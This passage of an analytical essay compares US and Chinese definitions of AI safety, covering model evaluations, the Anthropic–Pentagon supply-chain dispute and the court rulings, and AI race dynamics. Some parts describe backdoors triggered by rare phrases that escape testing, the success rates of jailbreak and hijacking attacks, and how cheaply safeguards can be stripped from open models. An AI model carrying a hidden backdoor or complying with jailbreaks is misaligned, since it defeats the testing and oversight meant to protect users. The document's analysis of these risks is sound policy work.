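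Most of the published studies have the same limitation. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes three European assessments of Chinese models: an Estonian analysis, an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome, and a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. The assessments report political controls that extend well beyond China's domestic taboos. The Estonian analysis found that DeepSeek left out key information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda, which is serious for Estonians, who have no particular stake in the dispute over Taiwan.

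Safety tests can measure how readily a model recommends force, without relying on a list of talking points. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave DeepSeek more than 400 crisis scenarios modelled on a standard academic dataset of military disputes. Its preferences resembled those of other models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation. Researchers can test any model this way, and a ministry in any country would want to know the results before letting a model advise it.

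The evidence of slant in American models mostly concerns party politics. The left-libertarian lean that Stray describes is close to the opposite of the present administration's views, so it is hardly a state narrative. There is good evidence that Chinese models repeat their government's line, but much less evidence on whether American models repeat the US government's. The best reason to expect a difference is that China's standard requires providers to screen for political content, while no American law requires this for public chatbots.

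The US and Chinese governments have similar hopes for their models. In its Action Plan, archived by AGORA, the US administration says it wants leading open models "founded on American values" and that such models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards. The Chinese State Council wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", which congressional investigators treat as evidence of a strategy to make other countries dependent.

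### What the later evaluations found

CAISI has moved towards measures that would suit any country's model. Its three main 2026 reports on Chinese models contain no score for Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The first of these, from May, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from psychological testing called item response theory. It assumes that the chance of model *i* solving task *j* depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

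p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI converts each model's ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The formula has no term for nationality, and a Chinese laboratory with the same tasks could check the result.

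It would not have all the same tasks, however, because some of CAISI's benchmarks are private. Hartford objects that outsiders cannot reproduce such tests, but CAISI has a good reason to keep them private, since a developer can train a model on public questions. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own suite, which it had fixed before seeing results, the lag was about eight months. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, so CAISI's private tests do not seem to be rigged.

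CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less than the nearest American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 finding. This shows that the agency does not publish only results that suit American companies.

In July, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI. The results complicate a claim by one supporter quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), who said the DeepSeek evaluation confirmed that Chinese models in general were easier to subvert. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks ever worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most overtly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused to help build working attacks in ten longer tasks that had no openly malicious framing. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than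 the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. Differences between Chinese companies, and between one year and the next, can evidently be large.

For the security tests, CAISI left the American developers' filters switched on and added none to the Chinese models. It explains that this matches what the public gets, since a downloaded copy comes without filters. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a download and an American subscription, but less fair as a comparison of developers. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

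Britain's AI Security Institute groups models by whether anyone can download them, rather than by country. It found that GLM-5.2, an open model, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. Because the leading open models are Chinese, this comparison covers many of the same systems as a comparison by country, but it suggests a different policy. A rule against publishing highly dangerous models would also apply to OpenAI and Meta, while a ban on Chinese models would not.

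UK AISI and CAISI worked together on the third report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had Moonshot's new model attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, whereas the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. On a separate test of building attacks, it scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for what Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, called "top, unnamed US models". Leaving the American models unnamed is a fault, because outsiders cannot repeat the comparison and only the Chinese company's weaknesses are on record.

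### When origin is evidence of risk

A defence ministry can reasonably ask where its software comes from. States differ in what their companies can build, how they have behaved, and what they can order a company to do, so a model's origin can be evidence about the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of this view, in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China. The committees argue that a company adopting a model also brings in the influence of the people who trained it, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing". They compare Chinese models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

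The best argument for naming adversary states is that models can differ in ways ordinary tests may not detect. A developer could plant a backdoor by training a model to behave normally until a rare phrase appears. If one ordinary input in a million contained that phrase, a tester who tried 10,000 inputs would have about a 1 percent chance of finding the problem. Hartford correctly notes that CAISI reported no such backdoor in DeepSeek's models, but a clean result cannot rule one out. Because tests can so easily miss a backdoor, it makes sense to ask who could order a developer to plant one. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company there has little chance of resisting in court.

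The same reasoning gives a Chinese ministry, and perhaps a German one, grounds to worry about American models. American law can compel companies to hand over foreigners' communications, although a company can challenge the order before a judge. A model's country of origin is therefore evidence of risk to particular users. An American agency choosing a supplier can reasonably rely on it and say so, but it can't reasonably count in a test meant to measure safety for everyone, because the risk depends on who the user is.

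A developer's nationality is much weaker evidence of how careful it is. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes DeepSeek's weak safeguards to the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. But American developers rush too, as Amodei complains. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai postponed the public release of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay was short, but someone who judged Z.ai only by its nationality would not have predicted it.

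*DeepSeek Jailbreaks and Power as Geopolitical Gaming*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that Western critics fault Chinese models for being both too restrictive and too permissive. These criticisms are compatible, since a model can refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square and still help with a phishing email. The post also proposes judging systems by their effects on people, regardless of where the systems come from, which is sound for most harms other than hidden ones.

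The committees cite an attack in late September and early October 2026, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models in American offices would not have protected those banks. The attacker needed a capable model that anyone could download, and an American one would have worked. The House Homeland Security Committee says anybody can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars.

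Security planners often don't need to name a country. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with more than 20 experts, ranked a strategy to deter "nation-state" theft or sabotage of AI first in importance, and its summary does not name the nations. Defenses that can keep out the best-funded intelligence service also protect a model from all the others. By contrast, the press release for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says in its subtitle that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models. That claim doesn't help an engineer decide what to test, though it may help to get a bill passed.

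### Rules about who may buy

A government can regulate conduct only where it can inspect and punish it. The United States can fine OpenAI for a reckless release but cannot effectively fine Zhipu, so it restricts what Zhipu can buy. Such restrictions use nationality as a proxy for conduct the government cannot police, and whether that is justified depends on the rule.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not sell its services, and it named China as an example. It said Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated. It also said they could use its models for military purposes or to train competing models.

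Anthropic could deal with part of this through a conduct rule that forbids distillation, and by watching for the large volumes of requests that distillation requires. The congressional committees report that Chinese developers evaded such limits with proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. But a company willing to use fraudulent accounts can also lie about who owns it, so the ownership rule falls most heavily on honest companies, such as a Chinese-owned accounting firm in Singapore.

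Legal compulsion is a better reason for the rule. A customer under a secret order could not admit it, and Anthropic would see nothing unusual until it was too late. Even so, the 50 percent ownership threshold is a crude test of control, because a state can control a company through a small stake and an investor with a large stake may be passive. The rule also doesn't cover all authoritarian governments, since Anthropic's list of supported countries has included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

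The United States began its current restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department said that China could use them for modern weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and for human rights abuses. A conduct rule that permitted sales to hospitals but forbade them to weapons laboratories would be very hard to enforce, because the same chips suit both, the buyer can resell or lend them, and American inspectors cannot enter Chinese data centres at will. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, alleges that even the existing controls failed to keep restricted chips from DeepSeek.

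This is the strongest case for a rule based on nationality, if the purpose is to keep chips from the Chinese army. Hardware that could prove how its owner had used it would weaken the case, but engineers have not yet built it in a form that rivals would trust. Anthropic also supports the controls to preserve America's lead. A rule about conduct could not do that, because a careful Chinese developer would still be a competitor. The US government has not treated the danger as absolute. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds, a payment that does not make the chips any safer.

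The US government lifted its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models once the company had added safeguards. The government presumably feared misuse of the models' hacking ability, since safeguards would not have addressed a fear of foreign access in itself. It accepted a rule about conduct instead of one about borders, and could do so because Anthropic was under US jurisdiction.

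The controls also had a gap that no American export rule can close. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 that same month for anyone in the world to download. Cyber Security News' *China's New Zhipu AI Reportedly Matches Claude Mythos in Vulnerability Detection* exaggerated the contrast between the controls and this open release. On CAISI's test of building attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and the earlier Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. That difference had apparently disappeared by September, when, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

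## Whether courts, elections and the public can correct the definition

One reply to the symmetry claim is that citizens of a democracy can challenge its definition of safety by suing the officials who apply it, criticising them in print and voting them out. The Chinese critics never answered this. The reply faced a hard test in 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk after a dispute over two safety limits, and Anthropic sued.

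### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had looser terms of use than ordinary customers. By January 2026 these terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but they had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks a target without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

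In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, it said the law had fallen behind the technology. An agency could lawfully buy location records and have a model combine them with other purchased data into profiles of everyone in a city. No team of analysts would have had time to do that, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

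The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the dispute was more about who would decide on such uses than about any planned operation.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" and gave him three days to accept the new term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

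Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company of the radical left and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. Lin noted in an earlier opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) that the government had never applied this designation to an American company before.

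### Two ideas of a safe model

Both sides appealed to safety. Anthropic considered a model unsafe if an army gave it decisions it could not make reliably, while the Pentagon considered one unsafe if it might stop working during an operation.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, argued the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked the incident to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

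The worry about refusals has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Once Anthropic has delivered a copy, it cannot see what users type into it, alter it or shut it down, so it had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. By August the government had backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the argument that it did not trust Anthropic.

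A better argument for the government is about democracy. The America First Policy Institute, or AFPI, is a think tank aligned with Trump. Its lawyer Joel Thayer said that the people "most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Michael also testified that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could phone for permission when it needed an exception, and no commander would want to wait on the line during an attack.

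Still, the army can buy from someone else when a company declines a contract, so the company has not vetoed an operation. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Thayer replies that a supplier should not become embedded in military systems and then reserve a private veto. That objection is a good reason for ending a contract, but a much weaker one for classing the supplier with saboteurs.

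### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, enacted after a 2010 Senate report | Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
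| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Hearing | The government should have heard Anthropic first | Hearing Anthropic afterwards was enough |
| Result | The label is void, and so are the wider bans | The label stands |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the label did not fit the statute. The Pentagon's instructions under an earlier version of the law described the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Nothing in the statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

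Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," and her best evidence was how officials behaved. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Officials who feared sabotage would hardly have done either.

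The appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, took a different view of the other law. In D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Anthropic trains each version of Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it manipulates how the product works.
2. That could deny the Pentagon a function it needs. Testing the present version does not remove the risk, because the Pentagon will want later ones.
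3. The law does not require a bad motive. It depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority added that the president and the secretary must weigh the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often interpret a general word by the words around it. She concluded that the law covers subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

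Henderson's argument is stronger. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "adversary", but that change affects who can create a risk, and the judges disagreed about what that person must do. If openly limiting a product counts as manipulating it, nearly every software company that sells to the government manipulates its products. Frazier (2026) also argues, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that statements by members of Congress about the law suggest a narrower purpose.

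Party alone may not explain the rulings. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* noted, and President Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, also a Republican appointee, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

### Why both rulings could stand

The 2018 act sends all challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit. Lin therefore could not rule on the label issued under that act, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the label in her case. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower law. That law's definition is limited to adversaries, while the 2018 act's covers any person, so a company can fall under the 2018 act alone.

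This does not reconcile what the courts said about free speech, because the same First Amendment applies in both. Both courts considered the motives of the same officials in the same few weeks and reached opposite conclusions, though they reviewed partly different acts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal exclusion, while Lin also ruled on the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online, which contain most of the insults. But Lin found the formal label under the statute before her retaliatory as well, so the courts disagree, and only a higher court can settle the matter.

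For now the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems. Lin blocked the ban on other agencies using it and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The government had already narrowed the second ban during the lawsuit, before she ruled. Hegseth's post had said contractors could not use Claude even for work unconnected with the Pentagon, but government lawyers told Lin in March that contractors could, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

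Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government said it would appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. It argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

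### How much the lawsuit corrected

Anthropic, an American company, publicly refused its own country's military, sued, and won a ruling that the president's order was illegal. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing this to the People's Liberation Army. Retired officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups and others filed fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI's Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

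However, the correction has been slow and expensive. Nine months after Hegseth's decision, one of the two labels is still in force. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, it described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt or signed the contract while the judges deliberated.

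Both Lin and Katsas ruled on whether officials had used their powers lawfully, not on what a safe model is or whether AI surveillance is dangerous. American courts can therefore stop a government from punishing people who disagree with its definition of safety, but they rarely choose between definitions, as Congress can. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, "all lawful uses" would no longer include such surveillance, and Anthropic's clause would be unnecessary.

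### What a rival accepted

Hegseth told Amodei when they met that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, and the contract's restrictions were narrower than OpenAI's stated red lines. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, but the published wording gives his complaint some support.

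Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. That took some courage but did not change their employers' contracts. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Company policy is a poor substitute for legislation, even when the company is sincere, because a company that objects can lose the business to a competitor that doesn't.

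### Whose safety the two limits protect

Anthropic's surveillance limit covers Americans. Its lawyers and the judges sometimes speak of "domestic" surveillance, which would also include surveillance of a German tourist in New York. Under either wording, a journalist in Nairobi has no protection, and the same contract allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

This follows from Amodei's view that democracies may use tools against autocracies that they should not use at home. But Kenya is not an autocracy, and the limit makes no distinction between a Kenyan journalist and a Chinese general. The limit is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's opposition to domestic surveillance, which Defense News reports is based on fundamental rights. If privacy is a fundamental right, foreigners presumably have it too. Anthropic could consistently argue that a government can do more harm with knowledge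 of its own citizens, because it can arrest them, tax them and prevent them from voting. That would justify stricter limits at home, but not the absence of limits abroad.

The weapons limit, by contrast, would protect many foreigners, because the American military fights mostly overseas, where a faulty weapon might mistake them for fighters. American soldiers would benefit too. But this protection depends on Claude still being unreliable. Once a model can tell fighters from civilians well enough, Anthropic's stated reason for the limit no longer applies, and foreigners can no longer claim protection under it.

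Anthropic's definition of safety therefore contains a political commitment even where Anthropic uses it to resist the American government. The definition protects Americans from their own government and offers everyone else, at most, a promise about quality. The Pentagon never objected that this protection was too narrow, and nobody in either lawsuit represented the people the surveillance limit does not protect.

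### A review framework that voters cannot read

Elections can change the content of a definition more directly than lawsuits can. After the 2024 election, the new administration rewrote American safety documents within months. But people vote for a whole programme, and few can have chosen a president because of how he interpreted the word "manipulate". Between elections, public control depends on people knowing what officials are doing.

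The newest American arrangement has that problem. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, and the government then wrote a confidential, voluntary framework that gives it access to frontier models before their wider release. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (the group behind ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress, on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, on the right.

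They made three main arguments:

- **Accountability.** Early access could give the government the power to deny or restrict the public's access to a model. People should know on what grounds it would do so.
- **Competition.** If only the largest developers see the framework, smaller and open-source ones are at a disadvantage, and the largest may end up shaping the rules.
- **Legislation.** Congress cannot sensibly write its own rules for frontier AI without knowing those the administration already uses.

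The signatories rightly accept that officials may need to withhold some parts for security. Publishing the test questions would help developers cheat and might help attackers, but describing the kinds of danger that can delay a release would not help either group very much. The word "voluntary" is not very reassuring either, because the June export controls had already shown that the government can take a model away from its users.

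Secrecy also makes it impossible to ask the four questions that apply to any definition of safety. If the framework names China as the danger or exempts models built for the Pentagon, voters cannot find that out by reading it. China's standard for generative AI is more open in this respect because anyone can read it, including its political items.

The coalition wants the government to answer to the American public, and it says publication would help the United States "maintain its lead over China in the AI race". But its appeal does not mention anyone else who will be affected by the models.

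Others doubt that disclosure would be enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies police themselves. Amodei compared his proposed outside evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervision works because the law requires it and regulators can impose ruinous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and says that if they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

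PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts interviewed by the Associated Press similarly suspected the two companies of trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. This complicates the view that Anthropic stands for public control and the Pentagon against it. Voters did not choose Amodei or his two limits, even if many would approve of them.

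### Comment and debate in China

China also has channels for correction, and they sometimes work. In April 2023, its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI for public comment. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Companies and scholars objected. The final version, published in July, called instead for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted models that developers do not offer to the public. TC260 also publishes its draft standards for comment.

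Experts can also change the definition through debate about technical dangers. Chinese experts disagree about how urgent loss of control is, and some have taken their warnings to senior officials. TC260's latest framework goes further on the subject than the previous one.

Public criticism of the rules in China cannot extend to the Party's position. The 2023 rules kept their ban on content that incites subversion of state power, and the later standard listed the same item first. A Chinese engineer can say that an accuracy requirement is unworkable, but he would violate the ban if he said that citizens should be free to advocate a different system of government.

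By contrast, the final version of the American procurement clause on "ideological" content dropped most of the political wording after companies objected. The comments came mainly from industry, as they often do in China, but these affected the political part of the text.

The courts differ in the same way. Chinese law lets a company sue an agency over a particular decision, but it bars suits over acts of state in areas such as national defence, and over regulations themselves. Chinese judges also work under the Party's leadership. The D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the Pentagon, but it heard the case, and one of its judges published a dissent.

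### Fair procedure, and the people outside it

These differences support a philosophical argument for treating the two countries' definitions differently even where both are partial. Jeremy Waldron gave a well-known version of the underlying idea in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Applied to AI safety, it goes like this:

1. Reasonable people disagree about which harms from AI are serious enough to prevent.
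2. They still need one set of rules, because a developer cannot follow several incompatible ones.
3. Every possible set will suit some people better than others.
4. Those who lose have reason to accept the result if they had an equal say in it and can try to change it later.
5. So a partial definition can be legitimate if the procedure behind it is fair.

The argument gives the losing side a reason to put up with a rule while campaigning against it, but it does not make a definition correct, because democracies do not always choose wiser rules than one-party states. Conservatives had this reason to tolerate Biden's executive order, and progressives had it under Trump's. A Chinese democrat has no such reason to tolerate the clause on subversion, because the clause restricts the speech he would need to change it.

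The procedure has to be fair in practice, though. Retaliation against critics undermines the fourth step, because people cannot try to change a rule if the government punishes them for saying it is wrong. Secrecy undermines it too. The argument therefore supports the confidential framework less than the procurement clause, which officials revised in public. It also supports the Pentagon less if Lin was right about its motives than if Katsas was.

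The argument is weakest for people outside the country's borders. Its fourth step appeals to people who had a say, and a Pakistani villager under an American drone had none. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that if everyone whom a decision might affect should have a vote on it, almost everybody in the world should vote on almost everything. Few people want that, and no government will arrange it. But rejecting this remedy doesn't give the villager a reason to accept a definition of safety that omits him.

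Foreigners have some recourse. Allied governments can complain on behalf of their citizens. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi persuaded an American judge to suspend its Pentagon listing as a Chinese military company, and the Pentagon then removed it from the list. But Xiaomi, unlike the villager, had investors and business in the United States. Lin supposed that Congress had left the usual procedural protections out of the older supply-chain law because hostile adversaries are mostly "foreign actors who lack due process rights".

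A fair American vote goes a long way towards justifying a rule when Americans bear most of its consequences, as with rules on what a chatbot in a government office may tell them about race or history. But most of the people affected may live elsewhere when a rule covers whom a model may be used to spy on, what it may target, or which countries may buy the chips it runs on. The American procedure can justify such a rule to Americans, but everyone else needs a reason that does not depend on having had a vote, such as a limit that protects them too.

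## Whether the democratic-lead argument makes catastrophe more or less likely

People outside the United States would have a good reason to accept an American lead in AI if it made a worldwide catastrophe less likely. Supporters of the democratic-lead argument say it would, because a country that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead and can bargain from strength. Critics say that trying to get far ahead, and naming China as the enemy to do so, makes catastrophe more likely. Evidence could in principle settle this disagreement, since it is about cause and effect.

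### Two chains of cause and effect

The supporters' chain has four steps, and each should leave traces that an outsider could look for:

1. Restrictions on China lengthen the American lead. The gap between the best American and Chinese models should be wider than it would have been without them.
2. American developers spend the extra time on safety. They should hold back finished models for longer when the gap is wide than when it is narrow.
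3. The extra time makes models safer. Models that developers held back for longer should fail less often in tests and in use.
4. China accepts limits because it cannot catch up. Its offers in negotiations should improve as it falls further behind.

The critics' chain starts from what Americans say about China:

1. Politicians and companies describe AI as a race against an enemy. Nobody disputes this.
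2. Lawmakers weaken safety rules, and developers hurry. Bills should fail because of the argument about China, and not only because companies dislike them.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that they must catch up at any cost. Their plans and spending should change after American statements or restrictions.
4. The public and officials turn against cooperation. Governments should pass up agreements that they would otherwise have made.

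Both arguments could be right. A lead might allow a year of safety work while the campaign to gain that lead ended any chance of a treaty. The overall risk would depend on which effect was larger.

### A game with two players

A small example shows how much depends on the length of the lead and on trust. In it, America and China each choose to develop AI carefully or fast. The scores below are invented. America's score is listed first, and higher scores are better.

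| Choices | Short lead | Long lead | Long lead that China fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| America careful, China fast | 0, 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| America fast, China careful | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both fast | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If America is careful while China rushes, America falls behind and scores 0 when its lead is short, but stays ahead and scores 2 when its lead is long. With a long American lead, China also gains little from the risk it took.

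Suppose America thinks China will be careful with probability *p*. With a short lead, care is worth 4*p* to America on average, and speed is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so care is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. The same calculation applies to China, so two countries that distrust each other will race even though both would prefer not to.

With a long lead, America does better by being careful whatever China does, so it doesn't need to trust China. To be careful too, China only needs to see a better than one-in-four chance that America will be careful. Anthropic hopes for this outcome.

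The last column changes only China's score when both countries are careful, which is now 0 because China expects America to use its lead against it. China therefore does better by going fast whatever America does. America stays careful and scores 2, which is half of what it would get if China weren't afraid but more than it would get from a race. But if China's haste shortens the lead, both countries are back in the situation in the first column, with less trust than before.

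Whether the argument makes catastrophe more or less likely therefore depends on what China expects an American winner to do. Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside, so a Chinese official who has read him has reason to expect an American winner to try to undermine China's government.

The supporters have a stronger case if China would race whatever America did. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing commonly claim this. If they are right, trust is irrelevant and only a long lead can make America careful. America would go fast with a short lead (1 against 0) and slow down with a long one (2 against 1).

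Real governments know less than these players do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and by how much. America also contains several competing players, so a long lead over China would not stop OpenAI from hurrying to beat Anthropic. This is why Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on common limits.

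A country that fears falling behind in AI might sabotage or attack its rival, as well as speed up its own work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless software, but they think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also makes a race so dangerous.

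### Has a lead made anyone careful?

Chinese models have usually trailed by well under a year, so nobody has seen how American developers would behave with the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that such a lead could last. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. That figure is now old, and CAISI's later tests show that the lead has not disappeared. Supporters can add that the lead would be smaller without chip controls. They may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

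The little evidence on whether a lead makes AI developers more cautious is mixed. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview when no Chinese model could match it, as supporters of the democratic-lead argument would predict, but Z.ai also delayed GLM-5.3, even though it was behind.

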